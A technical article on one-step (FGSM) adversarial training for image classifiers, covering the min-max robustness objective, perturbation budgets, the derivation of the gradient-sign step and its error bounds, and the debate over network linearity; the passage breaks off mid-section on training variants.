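# One-step adversarial training: the gradient-sign approximation to robust optimisation

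## What adversarial training optimises

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to keep its answer the same when someone makes small changes to an input to mislead it. In ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts the classifier to make fewer mistakes on labelled examples. In adversarial training, a search first finds the change to each example, within a fixed limit, that most increases the classifier's error, and the optimiser then adjusts the classifier using the altered examples. Researchers have developed the method since 2013, mainly on images. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted it among the few defences that newer attacks had not broken.

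Finding the most harmful alteration exactly is infeasible for a large neural network, so practical versions of the method approximate it. The fastest approximation takes a single step and needs one extra gradient computation per example. How good that step is depends on the optimisation problem it approximates.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an input x, the list of the image's pixel values, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network the scores depend on the weights θ, often millions of numbers, and training means choosing these weights. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.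 The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

To train the network, an optimiser uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of J with respect to θ, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step against it. Backpropagation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker can use this gradient, which ordinary training does not need, to tell which pixel values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss.

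An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the first ones in deep networks (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). In their best-known demonstration, they altered photographs of various things too faintly for a person to notice, and the network then labelled every one of them "ostrich".

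### Perturbation sets and the budget

Training a network to resist slight changes to its input requires a definition of "slight". The attacker adds a change δ to the input x, so the network receives x + δ. The perturbation set contains all the changes the attacker may make. Researchers nearly always define it as a ball, which contains every δ whose size, in some norm, is at most a radius ε, called the budget. Three norms are common.

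- The ℓ∞ ball contains every δ with maxⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ ε. Each pixel value may move by up to ε, whatever the others do.
- The ℓ2 ball contains every δ with √(Σⱼ δⱼ²) ≤ ε, which limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- The ℓ1 ball contains every δ with Σⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ ε. The attacker has a fixed total to spend, and may spend all of it on one pixel.

Most work on one-step training uses the ℓ∞ ball, and the usual budget for small colour images is ε = 8/255. Digital images generally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255, so this budget lets every red, green and blue value move up or down by eight levels. A red value of 120 can move to anything from 112 to 128, while a red value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, the lowest valid value. Eight levels is a small change to one pixel, but an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values and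 the attacker may change all of them at once. At a corner of the ball, where every value changes by the full 8/255, the Euclidean distance from the original image is about 1.74, some 55 times the change in any single value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the original argument for a small ℓ∞ budget, based on precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A budget of 8/255 is eight times too large for this argument. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a looser argument, in which the ball approximates the set of images a person would see as the same.

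A budget of 8/255 has since become a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers whose most reported ranking uses small colour images at this budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the budget is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch almost all the altered images, and detection is even easier at higher resolutions. This is a fair objection to using the leaderboard as a guide to real attacks, but it matters less when comparing two training methods at the same budget.

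Five datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive them at around 224 by 224, or about 150,000 input values. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so researchers allow a much larger perturbation budget there than on the other datasets, often ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget has a natural ceiling of 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than that can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

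### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the sum of J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each term with the worst value that the loss takes anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current network. It holds the weights θ fixed and finds, separately for each example, the allowed change δᵢ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the changed inputs. The attacker picks δᵢ after seeing θ, so the formula assumes an opponent with full knowledge of the network.

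Adversarial training uses worst-case changes to the training images because random noise, though much simpler to add, barely protects against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise as a control on MNIST, with ε = 0.25. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. Random changes mostly cancel out because their expected effect along any fixed direction is zero, while an attacker chooses small changes whose effects add up.

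The worst-case form also gives a guarantee. If the largest cross-entropy loss in the set around an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. This guarantee requires the true maximum. A search may find only a low loss because the network is robust or because the search stopped at a mediocre δ, and training on that loss does not distinguish the two cases.

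The inner maximisation has an exact formula for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. A deep network's loss is not a concave function of the input, so it can have many separate peaks, and climbing from one starting point leads to a peak without revealing whether a higher one exists. Exhaustive search is infeasible, since checking only the corners of the ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image would mean evaluating 2³⁰⁷² points. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, call the exact solution intractable in general. The maximisation must also be repeated for each image in every batch, because each weight update changes the loss. A hundred passes over CIFAR-10 therefore require five million inner searches.

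*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) makes the inner problem easier by replacing the ball with a finite list of candidate inputs for each example. The largest loss on a list equals the largest weighted average of the losses, over all non-negative weights that sum to one. That average is linear in the weights, so the new inner problem is concave and easy to solve. However, the model is not trained against damaging changes that are missing from the list.

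### Where the formulation came from

The idea of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is much older than neural networks. MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald* traces its use in statistics to a 1939 paper in which Wald defined loss functions and minimax decision rules, which keep the largest expected loss as small as possible. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved that such rules exist under rather weak conditions, using theorems about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

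Robust optimisation applied the idea to problems with uncertain data. The standard textbook, *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), opens with a case much like an adversarial example. In a benchmark linear program with 1,000 variables, errors of 0.1% in the coefficients of one constraint can make the supposedly optimal solution violate that constraint by as much as 450% of its right-hand side. The book's remedy is to specify an uncertainty set, the values the data might take, and to solve the "robust counterpart", the problem of finding the solution with the best worst case over that set. For linear programs, unlike neural networks, the robust counterpart stays tractable under mild conditions on the set, and robustness worsens the objective only slightly. Protection against 0.1% errors worsened it by less than 1% on every problem in the benchmark library.

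The work on networks began from the attack. To find their adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label y′ and solved

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2 + J(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y')\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

Szegedy and colleagues searched for a small change to the input that would produce a chosen mistake, whereas the inner maximisation fixes the size of the change and looks for the largest loss. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate the function's curvature, and trained on the resulting examples. Goodfellow and colleagues said this search took too much computation to run inside a training loop, and replaced it with a single step along the sign of the input gradient (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM). They remarked that training on such examples could be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary,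 but mostly treated it as a regulariser, a way to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

In November 2015 two groups turned that remark into the definition of the method. Shaham and colleagues started from robust optimisation. They gave each training example its own uncertainty set, wrote down the sum of maxima above, and derived the gradient-sign step as an approximate solution for the ℓ∞ ball. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) objected that earlier adversarial training was heuristic, with no analysis showing that it produced robust classifiers, and arrived at the same nested formula. They also observed that if J simply counts mistakes, the objective becomes the number of errors under attack. Cross-entropy is thus a smooth substitute for this count, which is the quantity people care about. Both groups then replaced the loss, or the network's output,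 with a linear approximation, which made the inner problem easy to solve but meant that they solved the original objective only approximately.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the objective, writing it as an average over the whole data distribution, and spent more computation on the inner part. Their attack, projected gradient descent with k steps or PGD-k, starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball around it, and repeats this update k times:

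$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta,\ x^{(t)},\ y)\right)$$

Each round computes the input gradient at the current point and moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. ("Descent" refers to the loss with its sign flipped.) The projection Π then returns the result to the nearest point in the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection just clips each value. The red value of 120 from the earlier example can range from 112 to 128. If it has reached 127, a step of two levels would bring it to 129, and the projection would return it to 128. For an ℓ2 ball, the usual version scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign.

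On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of two pixel levels each and a perturbation budget of eight levels. The steps can cover fourteen levels in total, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball with steps left to change direction. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and updating the weights requires one more of each, so PGD-7 training needs about eight times the computation of ordinary training.

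To test whether PGD finds the maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. They concluded that the inner problem is tractable in practice and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The agreement between runs is suggestive, but all the runs used the same algorithm and could share a weakness. Croce and Hein later attacked robust networks from Mądry and colleagues' work with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It reached a higher loss than the fixed-step versions they compared it with, whatever the number of iterations, so fixed-step PGD had been stopping somewhat short of the maximum.

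### Clean and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise a trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them within the budget. Mądry and colleagues reported both for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
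|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the 20-step attack from almost nothing to nearly half, but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Robust accuracy means little without knowing the attack, since the same network in the second row scores 56.1% or 45.8% depending on how hard the attacker searches. The true robust accuracy is the share of images that no allowed change can make the network misclassify. It can be no higher than the accuracy measured under any attack, because an attack can miss a change that works.

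For this reason, researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed suite of four attacks. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD, the third is another gradient-based attack called FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

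## Deriving the one-step perturbation and its error

A one-step attack replaces the loss with an approximation so simple that the worst change has a formula. Hold the weights and the label fixed, and write J(x) for the loss at an image x and g for its input gradient there. The first-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$J(x+\delta)\ \approx\ J(x)+g\cdot\delta\ =\ J(x)+\sum_j g_j\delta_j$$

J(x) does not depend on δ, so maximising the right-hand side means finding the allowed δ with the largest g·δ.

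### The best step in each ball

In the ℓ∞ ball, each δⱼ can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the other coordinates, so the attacker can maximise the sum of the terms gⱼδⱼ by maximising each term separately. The best choice is +ε where gⱼ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives the FGSM step δ = ε·sign(g). Only the signs of the gradient's entries matter, so a pixel value that barely influences the loss changes by as much as the most influential one. Where the limits on valid pixel values exclude part of the ball, the allowed changes still form a box, and clipping the step to that box still maximises the sum.

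The ℓ2 ball constrains the coordinates of δ jointly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points along g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε. The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the |δⱼ| to ε. Changing coordinate j by one unit increases g·δ by at most |gⱼ|, so the best step puts the entire change on the coordinate with the largest |gⱼ|.

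| Ball of radius ε | Best step | Rise in the approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ±ε on the coordinate with the largest gradient, 0 elsewhere | ε‖g‖∞ |

Shaham and colleagues derived all three steps from one rule, steepest ascent in the chosen norm. They found that the ℓ1 step could make an MNIST network with 99.09% clean accuracy misclassify some digits by changing a single pixel.

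The last column of the table contains dual norms. The dual norm of g is the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has size at most one, so to first order the loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state this as a lemma for every norm. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are each other's duals, ℓ2 is its own dual, and in general ℓp pairs with ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, give the best step as

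$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\ \mathrm{sign}(g_j)\left(\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q/p}$$

At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the entries approach equal magnitude, which gives the FGSM step in the limit. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the largest entry.

The same ε allows very different amounts of change in different ℓp balls. To compare them fairly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply the ℓ∞ radius by d^(1/p), where d is the number of input values, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of about 96 in ℓ1 and 1.74 in ℓ2, the latter being the distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ ball to a corner.

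### A full-length Frank-Wolfe step

Maximising a linear approximation over a convex set is also one step of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Each round starts from a current point δ in the set, finds the point δ̄ of the set that maximises the linear approximation at δ, and moves a fraction t of the way there, to δ + t(δ̄ − δ). Because the set is convex, this new point also lies in it, so the method never needs PGD's projection. One round from δ = 0 in the ℓ∞ ball with t = 1 gives ε·sign(g). *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that its attack reduces to FGSM in this case.

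Viewed as a single Frank-Wolfe step, FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at x and moves all the way to the boundary of the perturbation set. A Frank-Wolfe attack with more steps can revise both the direction and the distance.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts show that the perturbation after K rounds in the ℓ∞ ball is a weighted average of the K sign steps. If no sign changes between rounds, every sign step is the same corner of the ball, and the extra rounds gain nothing over FGSM. If signs change, the entries partly cancel and the perturbation ends up inside the ball. For example, if an attack takes two equally weighted rounds and a quarter of the signs flip between them, those entries average to zero and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is √0.75, or about 87%, of the maximum.

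The length therefore indicates how well the gradient signs agree along the path. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured it for 20-round attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using three network architectures. It was close to the maximum for networks trained with PGD-10, so most of the 20 rounds on those networks moved toward nearly the same corner. It was lower for ordinarily trained networks.

### Logistic regression, where the direction is exact

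Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It computes a score w·x + b and predicts the sign of the score. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The input gradient is

$$g=-\,y\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,w,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the margin is linear in x, the gradient of the loss with respect to x varies in length but always points in the same direction for a given label. The loss depends on x only through the margin and rises whenever the margin falls, so the allowed change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The one-step formula gives exactly this change.

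Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313. Since σ(−1) is 0.269, the gradient is (−0.538, 0.269, −0.134). With ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which moves the input to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The new margin is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the loss rises to 0.420. The first-order expansion gives the exact worst-case direction, but it predicts a loss of only 0.407 because the loss rises faster as the margin shrinks.

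| Ball, radius 0.1 | Step | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.65 | 0.420 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022) | 0.77 | 0.380 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.371 |

The ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin most here because, at equal radius, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball. Rescaling the radii by d^(1/p), with d = 3, reverses the order. The ℓ2 attack, with radius 0.173, then reduces the margin to 0.60, and the ℓ1 attack, with radius 0.3, reduces it to 0.40.

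The margin fell by 0.35 under the ℓ∞ attack, which is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3.5. The same holds for every input, since the best step against a linear score always gains ε|wⱼ| on each coordinate. Adversarial training of logistic regression therefore needs no search at all. It minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\right)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective, although their printed formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = +1. They compared it with L1 weight decay, a standard regulariser that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. Weight decay puts the penalty outside the logarithm, while adversarial training puts it inside, where its effect shrinks once the classifier is confident. In the example, the attack adds 0.107 to the loss at a margin of 1. With the same weights and a margin of 5, it adds less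 than 0.003. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 would add 0.35 in both cases. The effect shrinks only if the classifier reaches large margins, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training makes a model that already underfits worse.

With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage from an attack even more. It penalises the worst change to each class score separately, but a real attacker must choose a single δ, which usually isn't the worst for every score. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. For L1 weight decay on the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was already too large, and the network stayed at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but did not improve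 test accuracy.

### How far the step can fall short

A deep network's gradient changes direction from point to point, so the one-step change can miss the maximum. To bound the loss it misses, suppose that the first-order expansion is off by at most ½β‖δ‖² everywhere in the ball, where β is a constant that measures curvature and ‖·‖ is the norm that defines the ball. Let δ̂ be the one-step change and δ* the true worst change. Then

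$$\begin{aligned}J(x+\hat\delta)&\ \ge\ J(x)+g\cdot\hat\delta-\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon^2\\&\ \ge\ J(x)+g\cdot\delta^*-\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon^2\\&\ \ge\ J(x+\delta^*)-\beta\varepsilon^2\end{aligned}$$

The middle line holds because δ̂ maximises g·δ over the ball. The other two lines apply the bound on the expansion's error, one at δ̂ and the other at δ*. The loss at δ̂ is therefore within βε² of the true maximum, and halving ε cuts this bound on the gap to a quarter.

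People usually measure smoothness in the ℓ2 norm, by how fast the gradient changes per unit of Euclidean distance. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball has ‖δ‖₂² = dε², so the bound becomes βdε². At ε = 8/255, ε² is only about 0.001, but for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, dε² is about 3. The bound then guarantees a loss within 0.1 of the maximum only if β is at most about 0.033. For ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 4/255, dε² is about 37, and for MNIST at ε = 0.3 it is about 71.

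Many networks have no finite β because they use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and make the gradient jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Between jumps, the network's scores are linear and their second derivatives are zero, but only over tiny regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, therefore measured curvature by comparing gradients a finite distance apart.

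Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a measure that needs no β. They define γ as the largest error of the expansion anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|J(x+\delta)-J(x)-g\cdot\delta\right|$$

Replacing ½βε² with γ in the argument above shows that the step comes within 2γ of the maximum. Qin and colleagues estimated γ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 while training a wide network against different numbers of PGD steps. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, which puts the one-step loss within about 0.2 of the maximum. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, partly because a network can lower its training loss by making the attack's approximation fail. The resulting bound of about 20 is useless, since a network guessing evenly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. The true values of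 γ may be higher, because Qin and colleagues searched for the largest error with 50 steps of PGD and could have missed it.

The one-step attack can overshoot the point of highest loss. Suppose the input is a single number and changing it by δ raises the loss by δ − 10δ², with ε = 0.1. The gradient at zero is 1, so the attack moves to δ = 0.1, where the gain is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. An attack with steps of 0.025 first reaches 0.025, where the slope is still positive at 0.5, and then 0.05, where the gain is 0.025, the largest possible. The slope there is zero, so a third step would leave it in place. With ε = 0.12, the one-step attack would lower the loss by 0.024. The error bound βε² holds in both cases. Here β is 20, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.2, eight times the actual shortfall of 0.025.

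FGSM can also step to the wrong corner. Suppose perturbing two inputs by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the loss by δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 5δ₁δ₂, again with ε = 0.1. The gradient at zero is (1, −0.1), so FGSM steps to (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.06. The corner (0.1, 0.1) raises it by 0.14. The slope in δ₂ becomes positive once δ₁ exceeds 0.02, but an attack that computes the gradient only at zero cannot detect this change. An iterative attack with steps of 0.025 moves the wrong way in δ₂ once, then reverses direction and reaches the better corner on its sixth step. FGSM is especially prone to this error because it moves each input by the full ε, even when the slope is weak and unreliable.

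On real networks, the shortfall depends heavily on how the network was trained. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network within a budget of 4/255. It kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, so the single step missed a successful attack on more than a third of the test images. Fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples changed these figures to 61.0% and 56.9%. By contrast, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reported that first-order predictions closely matched the damage in their experiments, but they mainly related average damage to average gradient size. An average can match the prediction well even when the step fails on many individual images.

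### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at FGSM through a theory of why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". The sign step changes each input of a linear unit by ε. If the unit has d inputs and an average weight size m, its output shifts by εmd, which grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output shifts by 0.96, whereas random changes of +ε or −ε would typically shift it by about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because their designers choose nearly linear units, such as ReLU and maxout, to make training easier.

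Their main evidence was that the easily computed step worked. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a logistic regression classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, with differently scaled pixel values and ε = 0.1, a maxout network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. When they varied ε along the sign direction for one MNIST digit, the class scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε rather than in isolated pockets.

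Linearity would also explain why an example made for one network often fools another, if all of them resemble the same linear classifier. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a maxout network's adversarial examples on a linear classifier and on a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and radial basis function networks both erred, they did so 54.3% of the time.

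Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument about dimension unconvincing. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the ordinary score w·x also grows in proportion to d, so the attack's relative effect stays constant. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error, and the changes needed to fool them looked equally large.

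Tanay and Griffin also built a two-class problem in which the left half of each image is noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and changing its prediction requires turning the right half grey and then the opposite shade, which a person would also see as a change of class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They propose instead that adversarial examples occur when the classifier's boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. The boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary without reducing accuracy, and a small perturbation in such a direction can then move an image across it.

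Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the linear account but corrected the growth rate. Standard initialisation scales the weights of a unit with d inputs in proportion to 1/√d, so the effect of the attack grows with √d rather than d. They proved this for most common architectures at initialisation, and in their experiments the dependence persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. Their result differs from Tanay and Griffin's because the ordinary score grows at different rates in the two cases. If the weights are random relative to the image, the terms of w·x mostly cancel and the attack's effect grows faster than the score by a factor of √d, but if the weights match a pattern in the image, as they do for an enlarged digit, the two grow at the same rate. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any new information, so the MNIST test is a special case, though it refutes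 the claim that more pixels always make a model more vulnerable.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) have since proved, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, that a single step succeeds on networks with random weights. They consider a network with one output, whose sign is the predicted class, and an input of Euclidean length √d. With high probability, the output f(x) and its gradient both have size around one. The gradient also stays nearly constant over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign, and for large d this step is tiny compared with the input. Their error bound is a relative version of the one above. If the expansion predicts a change of η in the output, the true change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient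 over the distance travelled.

Their proof covers smooth units in networks whose width grows more slowly than exponentially with d, and ReLU units in a narrower range of widths. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and extended the result to deeper networks and many more kinds of unit. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient direction, not throughout a neighbourhood. They also point out that rival explanations from high-dimensional geometry explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why they are so easy to find. However, all of these theorems concern ℓ2 steps on untrained networks, and training changes the gradients a great deal.

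Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity of trained networks directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of many pieces of its input space, and their algorithm finds every piece along a given line. They compared the line from an image to its FGSM version, in cases where the step changed the prediction, with a line of the same length in a random direction. If the network were strictly linear around the image, both lines would stay within one piece. Both crossed many pieces, and the FGSM line usually crossed more. On one of their two image datasets, with ordinary training, the median ratio of pieces on the FGSM line to pieces on the random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

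Counting pieces is a harsh test, since a network's output along a line can have many small kinks and still be nearly straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the argument needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error above 250%. This is strong evidence against treating the first-order expansion as accurate for an ordinary network.

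This is weaker evidence against the claim that a linear step is enough to fool a network. The rise in loss along the line depends only on the gradient's component in the direction of travel, averaged over the whole distance. The rest of the gradient can vary widely while that average stays large and positive. This is consistent with the accuracy figures for ordinary networks, which FGSM reduces substantially and PGD reduces far more.

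The claim that networks are too linear has less support than the claim that they are linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained for robustness, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise found that adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that low curvature protects a network. For a given loss and gradient at the image, upward curvature lets the attacker reach the misclassification threshold with a smaller perturbation. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 and the gradient has length 1. With no curvature the attacker must travel a distance of 1, but with a second derivative of 4 along the gradient, a distance of 0.5 is enough. The loss does tend to curve strongly along the gradient. On their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient's alignment with the direction of greatest curvature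 averaged 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect and two random directions would score about 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument concerns a linear function with a steep slope. By the definition of γ, no change in the ℓ∞ ball can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ. If the loss is nearly linear, γ is small, but ε‖g‖₁ can still be large, and then the sign step raises the loss substantially. A network is robust when both terms are small, which is why some training methods penalise the size of the gradient directly.

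## Training on one-step examples and updating the weights

Shaham and colleagues describe one-step training as a short algorithm that alternates between changing the input by one step to increase the loss and changing the weights by one step to reduce it.

### One training iteration

An iteration starts with a batch B of labelled images and the current weights θ. For the ℓ∞ ball, it goes as follows.

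1. Run the batch through the network and backpropagate the loss to the pixels, which gives ∇ₓJ for each image.
2. Add ε to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract ε from every one whose entry is negative.
3. Clip the results to the valid range, 0 to 1.
4. Run the changed images through the network with their original labels, and backpropagate the loss to the weights.
5. Move the weights against the average of these gradients, scaled by a learning rate η.

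In symbols, with x̃ᵢ for the changed image,

$$\tilde x_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta,x_i,y_i)\right),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i)$$

Shaham and colleagues' algorithm requires the changed image to stay inside the uncertainty set. It has no separate clipping step, so clipping is necessary when that set excludes invalid pixel values. Each iteration takes two forward and two backward passes, so they expected training to take twice as long as usual. On CIFAR-10, their networks converged in about as many epochs as an ordinary network, so training took about twice the computation overall.

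The logistic regression from the previous section had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0, and the attack moved the input from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 0.420. At the changed input, the gradient of the loss is −0.343 × (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with respect to w and −0.343 with respect to b. With η = 1, the update gives w = (2.137, −0.897, 0.603) and b = 0.343. The worst loss in the ball then falls to 0.285. An update computed at the unchanged input would have lowered it only to 0.308.

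### Clean inputs, hidden layers and the sign

Shaham and colleagues updated the weights on changed images only. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead minimised a mixture,

$$\alpha\,J(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,J\left(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),\ y\right)$$

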